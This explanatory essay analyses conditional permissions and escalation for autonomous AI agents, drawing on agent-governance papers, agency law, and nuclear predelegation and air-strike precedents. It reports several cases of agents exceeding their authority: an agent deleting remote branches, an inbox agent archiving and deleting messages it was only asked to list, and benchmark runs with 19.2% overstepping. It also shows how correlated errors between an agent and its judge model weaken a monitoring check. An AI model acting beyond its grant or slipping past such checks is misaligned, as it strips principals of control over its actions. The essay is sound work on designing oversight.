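# Conditional permissions for autonomous agents: how a delegate interprets them and when it must escalate

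## The parts of a conditional permission

Delegation means letting someone else use your authority. Owners delegate to managers, managers to staff, and companies now also delegate to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a task, run commands and operate other software over many steps. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish delegation from merely splitting up work. They define it as transferring authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task, so both sides need clear roles and boundaries.

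A conditional permission allows a delegate to take certain actions without asking, but only while a stated condition holds. The delegate is the person or AI agent that acts under the permission. The senior authority is the person or body that grants it and keeps certain decisions for itself. The arrangement raises few difficulties when the condition is easy to observe, but when it is hard to observe, the delegate has to decide whether it holds, and the limit on the delegate's authority then depends on the delegate's own judgement.

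Suppose an online shop puts an AI agent in charge of its servers. New versions of the shop's software, called releases, sometimes break something. If the fault affects customers and the agent cannot reach the engineer on call for emergencies, the agent may undo the release without asking. It may never, on its own, delete data, spend more than $500 or change its own permissions.

This grant has five parts. The permitted actions are what the delegate may do without asking, in this case undoing a release. The condition is the fact the permission depends on, and the shop's condition combines two facts, one about customers and one about the engineer. Reserved decisions are those the delegate may never make alone, whatever it believes about the condition. The escalation trigger is the event or estimate that requires the delegate to stop and ask. In the shop, the delegate must ask if a repair would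 require deleting data, or if it wants to undo a release while the engineer is answering the phone. The fifth part is the channel for asking, a paging system that rings the engineer.

The condition depends on the channel, because the agent may undo a release only if the pager goes unanswered. Even then it may not delete data, including at three in the morning with the shop offline.

Written grants for AI agents tend to include only some of these parts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, requires an agreed scope that sets which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the model must pause for approval. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in fields such as allowed tools, latest time and maximum cost. There is no field for a condition like the shop's, so it would have to go under the constraints on a tool or into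 free text.

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give a fuller grant for an agent that rebooks business trips. The agent may act alone if the trip is domestic, the fare rises by no more than $200 and the cabin class stays the same. It must escalate if the trip is international, the fare rises by more than $200 or there is a visa risk. Neither rule covers a domestic flight within the fare limit but in a different cabin. Another clause of the grant does ("same cabin unless approved"), but the gap shows how easily two sensible lists can leave a case out. A delegate needs to know what to do with such a case.

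### Why not approve each action

The simplest alternative is for the delegate to ask every time. But waiting for an answer takes time, and while the shop's checkout is broken, each minute loses sales. Many requests can also make users less careful about what they approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% alone does not prove inattention, since most of the requests may well deserve approval. But OpenAI's rules also warn that repeated confirmation of trivial actions could train users to confirm everything.

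Anthropic's remedy, auto mode, uses a second model instead of the user to judge each risky action before it runs. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, including in a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. However, Anthropic sells the product, and the comparison is with an average user clicking through prompts. The company had earlier conceded that the change is arguably a regression for a user who reviews every action with care. The case against manual approval therefore depends on how people review actions in practice, and it is weaker when the reviewer is attentive and there are few requests.

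One supervisor may also have many delegates. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "span of control" from the study of organisations, where it means how many workers one manager can supervise effectively. They ask how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate, and they expect the answer to vary with the task.

The third reason, and the one the shop's grant depends on, is lost contact. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the complaint that per-action approval stops a developer from starting a large task and walking away. A user in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and had three code changes ready in the morning. During those seven hours, any question from the agent would have gone to someone who was probably asleep. The account is a vendor's success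 story and shows only that people now use agents this way.

In exchange, the senior authority gives up checking the facts itself at the moment of action. When the delegate is human, other restraints partly make up for this. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that professional responsibility, organisational norms, career incentives and penalties made delegated discretion tolerable, and that software agents do not inherently have or respond to any of them. An engineer who undoes releases carelessly risks her job, but the shop's agent faces no comparable risk, so whoever grants the permission has to put more of the restraint into the terms of the permission.

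*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that those terms should state which actions are reversible, which need review beforehand and which decisions nobody may delegate. It holds that accountable humans must settle these terms in advance and revisit them as conditions change, and that the scope of authority should narrow as the evidence gets thinner. The shop's permission fits poorly with that last principle. The engineer's silence widens the agent's authority even though the agent then knows less, having lost the person who could tell it whether the release matters. The reason for accepting this is what could be lost by waiting, not evidence that the agent is reliable.

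### Conditions that are hard to observe

Some conditions need no judgement from the delegate because software checks them. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, store permissions as a graph in which a line from Bob to an agent records that the agent may act for Bob. If a condition is attached to the line, the access-control software checks it each time the agent requests a file, and counts the line as present only if the condition is true at that moment. In their worked example, Bob delegates for one hour, after which the agent can no longer open the folder. Their other conditions are that the region is the EU or that the agent is operating inside the corporate network. The check offers no protection if the agent supplies the fact itself, because the software cannot verify it.

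Armesto and Kolb allow for conditions that someone has to infer. They put four tests to an action: whether it fits the request as meant, rests on admissible evidence, uses a permitted method and lies within the agent's authority. Where the answers come from natural language, retrieved documents or a model's judgement, only a probability is available, and the agent may take action $a$ if

$$\Pr[\text{all four tests hold} \mid h_t, K_t] \ge \alpha(R(a)).$$

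Here $h_t$ is the history of the task so far, $K_t$ is its written terms, $R(a)$ is the severity of the action, and $\alpha$ is the required confidence, which never falls as severity rises. A reversible formatting change needs only modest confidence, while a medical recommendation needs far more. Armesto and Kolb present a framework but no measurements. If the agent is overconfident, the inequality permits actions it was meant to block.

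Conditions resist checking for at least four reasons, and each reason calls for a different remedy.

The shop's first clause, that the fault affects customers, concerns a hidden fact. The clause is either true or false when the agent decides, but the agent sees only signs of which, such as a rising error count that might come from real buyers or from an automated test. Anthropic describes coding agents making mistakes about facts of this type, such as assuming that a shared resource is used only for testing, or that someone else's branch (a separate line of work on the code) is their own. Software could check a substitute such as "more than 2% of payments failed in the last five minutes". Because the clause has a definite answer, better instruments can help the agent find it.

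A condition can also depend on what another person intends. In one incident that Anthropic adapted from its internal log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. An agent cannot observe an intention directly, but it can check whether a recorded instruction names the thing in question. The natural remedy is to ask, so this kind of condition causes trouble mainly when the person is away or the agent sees no need to ask. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls for agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects, which leaves the agent to decide which gaps are mere details.

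Forecasts are even harder to check. Suppose the shop's management had written "if the fault will get worse before morning". No present fact can settle that for certain, and if the agent undoes the release, nobody will find out whether the fault would have got worse. The "visa risk" in the travel grant is also a forecast, though the same rule contains a fare limit that any program can check. To make a forecast checkable, the senior authority has to replace it with a present measurement, such as the number of orders stuck in the queue, and accept that the measurement will sometimes be misleading.

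The shop's second clause is that the agent cannot reach the engineer. The evidence for this is the agent's own failed attempts, and an unanswered page is equally consistent with a sleeping engineer, a muted phone and an out-of-date number. An agent that tries one number once will find the engineer unreachable more often than an agent that tries three numbers over ten minutes, so even an honest delegate can bring the condition about by searching badly. A checkable version would fix the search in advance, for example as two pages to the number on the rota, five minutes apart, with no acknowledgement. Sometimes the way the software is running makes the absence certain. Claude Code, for example, has a mode without a user interface, in which there is nobody to ask.

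A checkable condition that replaces a vague one can still be wrong. Suppose an agent may act if an engineer doesn't answer two pages. If the pages go to a dead number while the engineer is in the office chat, the agent has followed its instructions exactly, and management has written a bad rule. The checkable condition is still better in one respect, because management can find and correct a bad rule more easily than a bad judgement made inside a model.

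### Escalation as an operation

An agent escalates when it suspends an action, refers it to the senior authority and waits for the answer. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) specifies escalation as an operation with three inputs: the current state of the agent's work, the context needed for the decision, and the authority that will decide, which may be a human, an agent with greater authority or an external workflow. The system registers the request, notifies that authority and pauses the agent until a response arrives.

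Suppose the shop's agent finds that a damaged table of orders is causing the fault and that the quickest repair is to delete the table. The agent sends its request to the engineer. The context should include the evidence that the table is damaged, the proposed deletion and what the shop would lose. The saved state records which steps the agent has completed and which comes next.

Besides saying yes or no, the engineer in Tallam's scheme can let the agent proceed with fewer permissions, rewrite the action (copy the table elsewhere instead of deleting it), postpone it until some condition holds, have the agent return to an earlier state, or pass the question further up. Tallam distinguishes escalation from pausing and deferring, in which the agent waits for a fact, such as the result of a security check, and no one has to make a decision. Refusal differs from both. When Claude Code's auto mode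 blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually either finds a safer route or asks the user directly for permission. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals.

How much an escalation can achieve depends on when it happens. Tallam identifies the moment when a command leaves the agent and takes effect in another system as the last point at which anyone can stop the action without having to undo it. If an agent asks about a deletion after carrying it out, the answer can no longer prevent the deletion.

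Tallam gives the pause an optional time limit and the deferral a deadline, but the definition of escalation has neither, so an agent whose question goes unanswered keeps waiting. Designers therefore have to decide what the agent should do when nobody answers. Claude Code without a user interface terminates its process after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. In Armesto and Kolb's travel example, the agent gives up the fare it was holding if the escalation fails. The shop's management chose the opposite for one action and treats no answer as permission to undo a release, which is defensible only because someone can publish the release again the next day.

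### Allowed, correct and harmless

After the agent has acted, people tend to ask whether it did the right thing, which combines three questions: whether the senior authority allowed the action, whether the action was the correct response to the problem, and whether it did harm. One answer can be yes while another is no, as a few outcomes in the shop show. In the first three, the fault affects customers and the engineer is truly out of reach.

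| What the agent does | Allowed | Correct | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoes the release that caused the fault | Yes | Yes | No |
| Undoes a release, but the fault lay with the payment company | Yes | No | No |
| Undoes the faulty release, and customers lose their saved baskets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes a corrupted file that nobody needs, and the fault clears | No | Yes | No |
| Deletes the wrong file, and the shop loses a day of orders | No | No | Yes |

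People most readily excuse the kind of case in the fourth row. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example. Emily asks an agent to suggest which messages in her inbox she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. She checks, and nothing important is gone. The archiving and deleting were still out-of-authorization actions, meaning actions outside what the senior authority granted, whether or not they do harm. Being technically able to delete the messages did not give the agent permission to do so.

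Zhang and colleagues apply the separation in their test of AI agents. For each task, they specify the instruction, the criteria for completing it and the specific actions that lie outside it, then judge completion and overstepping independently. They found overstepping in 19.2% of runs. They also label separately whether the forbidden action would cause direct harm. Emily's agent would pass a test that checked only for harm, or one that checked only whether she got her list.

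Under OpenAI's rules, the model must keep to the agreed scope even if an action outside it seems to be in the user's best interest, and should ask for a wider scope instead. One objection is that forbidding harmless and useful actions helps nobody. But Emily learned that the deletions were harmless only by checking, and an agent whose oversteps she has to check has saved her little work. Strictness still causes problems when the permission is badly written, and Armesto and Kolb note that "authorized" means authorized under an explicit policy, which may itself be incomplete or unjust.

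The first question is especially difficult when the condition is hard to observe. Suppose the agent pages the engineer twice, gets no answer and undoes the release, but later learns that she was at her desk with a broken pager. The agent made an honest mistake but acted outside its permission if the condition was that she could not actually be reached, whereas it stayed within its permission if the condition was two unanswered pages. "Cannot reach the engineer" could mean either, and the shop's management should decide which it means before the first outage. Zhang and colleagues' test does not show how agents handle this case, because its forbidden actions are fixed in advance and its simulated user always answers when the agent asks.

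## How an uncertain condition comes to be judged met

To undo a release on its own, the shop's agent gathers evidence, forms a belief about the condition, decides whether that belief is strong enough to act on, and then acts. It can make a mistake at any of these steps, and it is seldom clear from the log of the final action which step went wrong.

At 2:10 a.m. the agent sees payment errors triple and gets no answer to its page. It might estimate an 80% chance that customers are affected and a 70% chance that the engineer is out of reach. The permission requires both, and if the two are independent, the chance that both hold is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. An agent that checks the clauses one at a time will find each probably true and may never notice that both together are less likely than either alone.

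The third step is deciding whether 56% is enough. The shop's grant sets no threshold, so the agent has to choose one, and two agents with the same evidence and the same belief can act differently. Armesto and Kolb's rule, which ties the required confidence to the severity of the action, would supply a threshold, but it only helps if the 56% is accurate.

Agents also don't always act on their beliefs. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, models asked less often during tasks than their own judgements suggested they should. A model that says, when questioned, that it would need permission for a deletion may still delete without asking.

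### When the condition is rare

When a condition rarely holds, an agent that judges it correctly 95% of the time can still be wrong most of the times it uses the permission.

In a hypothetical example, an agent considers 1,000 times whether its permission applies, for instance whenever the error count jumps. The condition holds 20 of those times. The agent recognises it in 95% of those 20 cases and wrongly judges it met in 5% of the other 980.

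| | Condition holds | Condition does not hold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finds it met | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| Agent finds it unmet | 1 | 931 | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The agent invokes its permission 68 times, and only 19 of those times, or 28%, is it right. The wrong findings outnumber the right ones because there are so many more occasions on which to make them. In general, if the condition holds on a share $p$ of occasions, the delegate recognises it at rate $t$ and wrongly finds it at rate $f$, the justified share of its uses is

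$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

If $f$ rises from 5% to 10%, the agent makes 98 wrong findings instead of 49, and the justified share drops to 16%. Better recognition barely helps. With $f$ at 5%, even an agent that never missed a real case would be right in only 20 of its 69 findings, or 29%. To be right half the time, the agent would have to lower $f$ to about 2%.

The same agent looks much better on a test in which the condition holds in half the cases, because 95% of its positive findings would be correct. Anyone who tests a delegate before granting a permission therefore needs to know how often the condition will hold in use, or at least to report $t$ and $f$ separately.

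The shop could also have the agent consider its permission less often. If the agent did so only after a separate monitor raised an alarm, and the alarms picked out 100 occasions including all 20 real ones, the agent would make 19 right findings and 4 wrong ones. That is probably too hopeful, because the remaining false alarms would tend to be the confusing cases, where the agent errs more than 5% of the time.

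The permission can be worth granting even if most uses of it are unjustified. If a needless rollback costs $500 and a night of broken payments costs $10,000, the shop gains from the arrangement even though the agent is wrong 49 times in 68. But management should know that most uses will take place outside any emergency, because it may believe that it has authorised a rare emergency measure.

### Several permissions for the same action

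A delegate often holds more than one permission that would allow the same step. The shop might let its agent undo a release if the engineer is out of reach during a fault, if a security alert names the release, if the database is filling up, if a partner company reports failed orders, or if the site becomes very slow. On an ordinary night none of these is true. If the agent wrongly finds each one satisfied 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one seems to apply is

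$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%.$$

With ten permissions, the chance of misjudging at least one is 40%. A manager who reviews the permissions one by one will see a 5% error rate each time and may find each acceptable. To keep the chance of at least one error at 5% with five permissions, the agent would have to misjudge each only about 1% of the time.

The errors may not be independent. If all five readings rely on one faulty error counter, they will tend to go wrong on the same nights, and the total chance of an error could be as low as 5%, compared with 25% if they never go wrong together. The calculation also assumes that the agent checks every permission with equal care. An agent that has already decided to undo the release can go down the list until it finds a permission that seems to apply, and its error rate is then likely to be higher on the last item than on the first.

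### A second reading

Requiring a second model to agree that the condition holds reduces wrong findings. Suppose this model, the judge, reviews each of the agent's 68 claims that the condition holds, as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode reviews risky commands. If the judge accepts 95% of the right claims and 10% of the wrong ones, about 18 of the 19 right claims and about 5 of the 49 wrong ones pass. The share of claims that are right rises from 28% before review to 79% after it, but the agent fails to act in one more real emergency.

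This result depends on the judge accepting only 10% of the agent's wrong claims, which are an unusual sample because they all looked convincing to the agent. If an automated test produced a burst of payment errors that looked as if they came from real customers, a judge that sees the same log may be convinced too. A judge that repeated all of the agent's mistakes would pass 18 right claims and 49 wrong ones, leaving the justified share at 27%, slightly lower than with no judge.

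Language models share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of pairs of judges in a group of ten. They estimate that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for averaging $n$ equally correlated measurements, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, gives the same figure.

A correlation of 0.21 sounds mild, but it does a lot of damage in the shop. On occasions when the condition does not hold, let the agent err at rate $f = 0.05$ and the judge at rate $g = 0.10$. The chance that both err is

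$$fg + \rho\sqrt{f(1-f)\,g(1-g)} = 0.005 + 0.21 \times 0.065 \approx 0.019.$$

Dividing by 0.05 gives the share of the agent's wrong claims that the judge now accepts, which is about 37% instead of 10%. About 18 wrong claims pass along with 18 right ones, so about half of the accepted claims are justified, instead of 79%. The 0.21 figure may not hold for judges of permissions, because Hossain and colleagues studied judges in evaluations of AI systems.

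Using a judge from another company helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, so agreement on correct answers did not count as similarity. It found that errors are more alike among models with the same developer or base architecture, but also among models that are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as capability rose, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among accurate frontier judges, including judges from different providers. A weaker judge might share fewer of the agent's errors but would make more of its own.

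Even a judge of another type may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge, on scoring work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at high reasoning effort. Possible causes include literal reading, similar training and conventions that the written criteria left out, but the data did not show which were responsible. The unwritten conventions matter most for permissions. If everyone at the shop knows that "cannot reach the engineer" includes trying the office chat, but the grant doesn't mention it, any judge that reads only the grant will miss it.

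Giving the judge different evidence therefore seems better than merely choosing a different model. For example, the agent could read the shop's own error log while the judge checks the payment company's records. A burst of automated tests would then mislead the agent but probably not the judge.

### Reading uncertainty in one's own favour

The calculations so far treat wrong findings as accidents. A delegate that gains from acting may make more of them, because it can believe what suits it when the condition is uncertain.

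Economists use the dictator game to study this in people. One participant, the dictator, divides money with another who has no say. Haisley and Weber (2010), in *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, let dictators choose between a fairly equal division and an unfair one, which was less generous and made the other person's payment depend on a lottery. Dictators were sometimes told that the lottery paid out half the time and sometimes given ambiguous odds, although the actual distribution of outcomes was the same. They chose the unfair option more often when the odds were ambiguous, even though people normally dislike unknown odds. The dictators also overestimated what the other person could expect to receive.

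An earlier version of the work, Haisley and Weber (2005), *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness*, reports that dictators held this optimistic view even when they were paid for accurate estimates. The view disappeared when the experimenters bound dictators to the attitude towards ambiguity they had shown at the start, before they had any reason to favour it.

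Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2019), in *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving*, doubt part of this interpretation. Dictators might give less under ambiguity simply because an uncertain gift seems worth less to them. Haisley and Weber also asked dictators to evaluate choices they had already made, so the inflated estimates could come from flattering memories instead of the decision itself.

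In their own experiment, they inferred excuses from choices alone. The experiment had 200 participants in France, and the analysis excludes 22 whose early answers were inconsistent. Each participant chose a charity, and the experimenters found the donation she valued as much as €10 for herself. She then made a series of choices between a lottery and a certain payment. One lottery gave her a 50% chance of €10. On average, participants valued this lottery at 47% of its full prize when the alternative was certain money for themselves, and at 75% when it was a certain donation.

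Suppose someone values €10 for herself as much as €20 for the charity. On these averages, she would give up the lottery for about €4.70 for herself, so she should also give it up for a €9.40 donation. In fact, she would hold out for a donation of about €15. She discounts the lottery for the risk that it pays nothing when the alternative is money for herself, but does so much less when that would lead her to give to the charity.

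The gap was 28 percentage points with known odds and 30 with ambiguous ones. Part of it is an artefact, because 71 participants refused to give up €10 even for the largest donation on offer, €30, and the scale is inaccurate for them. Excluding them, the gap was 17 points with known odds and 21 with ambiguous ones. When the charity held the lottery ticket instead, the gap was 9 points with known odds and 7 with ambiguous ones, and excluding the same 71 people made it too small to distinguish from chance.

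Garcia and colleagues found no sign that ambiguity provides a better excuse than risk with known odds, after accounting for people's usual dislike of ambiguity. So stating in a permission that there is a 70% chance the engineer is out of reach, instead of leaving the chance vague, may not stop a delegate from interpreting the uncertainty in whichever way suits it.

Self-interest also distorts simpler judgements. *Motivated Errors* (2022) found, in experiments with 5,432 subjects, that people made addition mistakes when these helped to justify selfishness, but not once the selfish motive was gone. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found that negotiators' views of a fair outcome were biased towards their own side.

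None of these people held a conditional permission, and the stakes were small sums, so we can't infer from the experiments how much a delegate's error rate would rise. Even a modest rise matters, because in the base-rate calculation, if a wish to act raises the rate of wrong findings from 5% to 10%, the share of the delegate's actions that are justified falls from 28% to 16%. The experiment in which dictators had to keep to their earlier attitude is another reason for the shop to settle what "out of reach" means before an outage.

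### Reasonable understanding and the stricter rule

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law that courts consult but are not bound by, provides a standard for deciding whether a delegate's misreading of a permission was excusable. Under section 2.01, printed in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a delegate (the "agent") has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the senior authority (the "principal") has communicated that the senior authority wants it to act that way.

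Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, extends the delegate's authority to acts "necessary or incidental" to the senior authority's objectives. Under that section, a reading of the senior authority's words is reasonable if it matches what the delegate knows the senior authority means by them. If the delegate does not know, the reading must be one that a reasonable person in its position would reach, given the circumstances the delegate has notice of and its duty of loyalty to the senior authority.

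Open Casebook illustrates the standard with Adam, who acts for Paul. If Adam is hired to auction Paul's painted figurines, he may accept bids without being told he can. If he is hired to buy gaming books, he may sign a purchase contract. But he may not agree to a clause sending Paul's claims over childhood bullying to arbitration, slipped in by a seller who is an old school enemy. In a real case from 2018, *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*, a tax and estate-planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form, and the court held that he had no authority to do so.

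Neither section mentions conditions, but the standard fits them fairly well. In the case of the engineer's broken pager, the test is what the agent could reasonably believe when it acted. The answer changes if the agent knew that management also expected it to try the office chat. Because the duty of loyalty is part of the test, a delegate that chose a reading for its own benefit cannot defend it merely by showing that the words allow it. Section 8.09 requires delegates to stay within their actual authority, so a delegate that makes a reasonable mistake about that authority has not broken this duty.

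A delegate that knows the condition holds on only 2% of occasions has notice of a relevant circumstance that a reasonable delegate would take into account. A belief with a 28% chance of being true is hard to call reasonable. But someone reviewing a single outage will see a jump in errors and an unanswered page, and will probably find the agent's conclusion sensible. Reviewers will see the pattern of 49 wrong findings only if they look at many occasions together.

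A stricter rule treats anything the senior authority did not grant as withheld. Taken literally, it would stop Adam from accepting bids and the shop's agent from restarting a server to finish undoing a release. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a milder version in software, a system called PAuth that permits the operations a user's task implies and asks the user's permission for all others. This still requires working out what a task implies. In practice, PAuth differs from the Restatement in doubtful cases, where PAuth asks the user and the law lets a reasonable delegate go ahead. Asking is usually safer, but the shop wrote its permission for nights when nobody answers.

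The stricter rule also doesn't help the agent judge whether the engineer is out of reach, which is the harder half of the problem. It limits which actions a grant covers, and the shop's grant plainly covers undoing a release. To help with that judgment, the rule must also say that a doubtful condition counts as unmet. Demanding stronger evidence might cut wrong findings to 1%, with the agent recognising only 70% of real cases. It would then be right 14 times and wrong about 10 times, so 59% of its actions would be justified, and it would fail to act in 6 of the 20 real emergencies.

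The Restatement assumes a delegate that owes duties and can be held accountable for breaking them. Open Casebook notes that Paul would not be bound by the arbitration clause, and leaves open what remedies the seller might have against Adam. An AI agent faces no such liability. Zhang and colleagues take their definition of agency from the Restatement, but their test does not assess whether an agent's interpretation was reasonable.

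For the shop, a mixture seems best. The agent can rely on a reasonable understanding of the permission for the small steps that a permitted action requires, such as the server restart, because no list can cover them all and a mistake there affects one step. It should treat the condition more strictly, at least where waiting would do little harm, because wrongly judging the condition met opens the whole permission.

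## Conditional authority in human organisations

People worked under conditional permissions long before software did, and a few of those permissions are well documented. President Eisenhower allowed some commanders to use nuclear weapons if there was no time to get a decision from him. In the war against Islamic State, American teams could bomb without the usual approval if allied lives were in danger. Airlines let pilots continue a landing only while the approach stays within set limits. Some of these conditions are easier to check than others. A pilot can read the aircraft's speed and rate of descent from the instruments, but a commander cut off from Washington might have had no way to learn what had happened there.

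### Nuclear weapons without the President

In the 1950s, a surprise Soviet attack could have killed the President or cut his communications, leaving commanders unable to get permission to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower therefore gave them permission in advance, a practice called predelegation. He first approved it for air defence over American territory, then issued a broader authorization in May 1957. Officials from the State and Defense departments turned this into detailed instructions, which they were still revising in May 1960. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) contains the instructions and records of Eisenhower's part in drafting them.

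The central clause, in the version that the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent to the head of Strategic Air Command, allowed him to use nuclear weapons when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the President or someone empowered to act for him (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*).

The permission also required one of the kinds of attack listed in the instructions: missiles launched at the United States from a submarine, air attacks on a major American force, a major assault on an area abroad that such a force occupied, or a nuclear attack on the United States. The list was meant to rule out a nuclear response to a minor clash. But as Burr points out, apart from the mention of missiles, it did not distinguish nuclear attacks from conventional ones. If Soviet-bloc armies had overrun American forces in West Germany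 with tanks, the American commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

A commander's duty to consult the President before firing depended on the target. The National Security Archive, a research group that won the release of several of these documents, explains that commanders could fire without consulting at incoming bombers or at submarines about to launch missiles. Eisenhower thought this much less serious because such targets were some distance from civilians. If Soviet forces attacked the United States or its forces abroad, the commander had to "make every effort" to consult, as far as he could without losing the forces under his command. If they attacked only forces abroad, he could strike the attackers but not Soviet territory, so only the President could decide to start a general nuclear war over a battle in Europe.

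The commander himself judged whether he had time to ask. The wording covered more than lost contact, since a commander who could reach the White House could still conclude that ten minutes was too long to wait. He would have been predicting that the delay would prove fatal, and nobody could have checked that prediction at the time.

The commander's permission to use nuclear weapons was to last only until it became possible to communicate with the President. It therefore ended when a call could get through, even if nobody had yet made one. This gave the commander a reason to keep trying to call, because if he stopped, he might go on using nuclear weapons without knowing that his authority had ended.

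The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* went further and prescribed the search for a working means of communication. The commander had to identify every possible means beforehand and be ready to use them all. He could assume that an attack on the United States had occurred only after establishing in this way that communications were impossible. Like the shop's rule of two unanswered pages, these instructions fixed the search before the emergency, but they also let him take silence as evidence of war. Much of the memorandum is still classified, and the missing passages may have required other signs of an attack.

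Silence is stronger evidence of an attack when the line rarely fails in peacetime. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that Pacific headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of almost every day. Suppose the chance of a Soviet attack on any given day was 1 in 100,000. An outage that happens daily anyway barely changes that chance. If the commander then tries every other channel, and in peacetime all of them fail together only once a year, a total failure raises the chance of an attack to about 1 in 275. Checking the other channels makes silence several hundred times more informative, but it is still a poor reason to assume a war.

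Ellsberg also reported that the Pacific commander, Admiral Harry Felt, passed the authority down to the next level of command on similar terms. Some of those officers were on ships and bases that regularly lost contact with Hawaii. In December 1958 Eisenhower had wanted to prevent commanders from handing the authority to subordinates, such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. Unless Felt had that approval, officers whom Eisenhower had never considered held a permission that depended on two unreliable radio links instead of one.

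Eisenhower worked hard on the wording. At a meeting in June 1958 he objected that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted a fast response might require more delegation. In November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to make sure the text did not give commanders licence, and he asked to approve any further guidance himself. The final instructions made each commander responsible for ensuring nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". Eisenhower also told Gates to meet the commanders in person so that they would all understand the spirit of the instructions as well as the letter, which suggests he recognised that careful wording could not settle every case.

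Eisenhower let only six or seven commanders read the grant, and they had to certify that they had shown it to nobody else. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, feared that allies would find out and try to restrict American weapons or expel American forces. The secrecy also made mistakes in the grant harder to notice. As late as 1976, a retired vice admiral told Congress that he seriously doubted Eisenhower had made such delegations. If senior officers did not know the permission existed, few people could have noticed a subordinate reading it too broadly.

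No commander ever used the authority, so there is no record of how well anyone judged the condition. The absence of a disaster is only weak evidence that they judged it well. An outage was easy to interpret correctly on a quiet day but would have been a real test during a crisis, and there were few crises. If commanders had a 63% chance of misusing the authority in each crisis, they would still get through three crises without misuse about 5% of the time. The documents are better evidence about drafting. A president who worried about this problem, and had years to revise the text, still had to let the commanders holding the weapons judge what counted as "urgency". According to Burr, the president had great confidence that his commanders would not overstep, so part of the safeguard was his choice of people.

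### Air strikes and the self-defence exception

Commanders used conditional permissions thousands of times in the air war against Islamic State. Between 2014 and 2019, the United States dropped about 112,000 bombs and missiles in Iraq and Syria. For much of that time, commanders worked with an escalation trigger called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the highest number of expected civilian casualties at which they could approve a strike without asking someone more senior. A former military lawyer explains in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* that the value determined who could approve an attack, not whether it could go ahead.

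The number reflected what Washington was prepared to accept. It was 30 after the invasion of Iraq in 2003, reportedly 6 there some years later, and as low as 1 in Afghanistan. It started at 0 against Islamic State, and officials later said anonymously that it was 5 for operations in Iraq. A soldier in the special operations drone programme told an intelligence official that anything "under 10" was fine. That may have been correct for his unit, since the value could differ between forces, but the public policy at the time was 0.

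The commander could check the numerical condition only against an estimate of how many civilians were near the target. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official, told Defense Daily that the military did not compare these estimates with actual deaths, partly because it had ended ground investigations in 2015. In 2003 he had worked from old census figures. Without such comparisons, nobody could tell whether strikes predicted to kill 4 civilians usually killed 4 or 40.

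In March 2017 an American aircraft bombed two snipers in a building in Mosul, and more than 100 civilians died when the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted. The general who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that he would have refused if he had known. A low cut-off value for expected civilian casualties could not have helped, because it only takes effect when someone expects casualties. The general's distance from the scene was part of the problem. According to a RAND study of the battle of Raqqa, reported in Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022), relying on air strikes made it hard to learn where civilians were sheltering, and more ground troops could have found out from local people.

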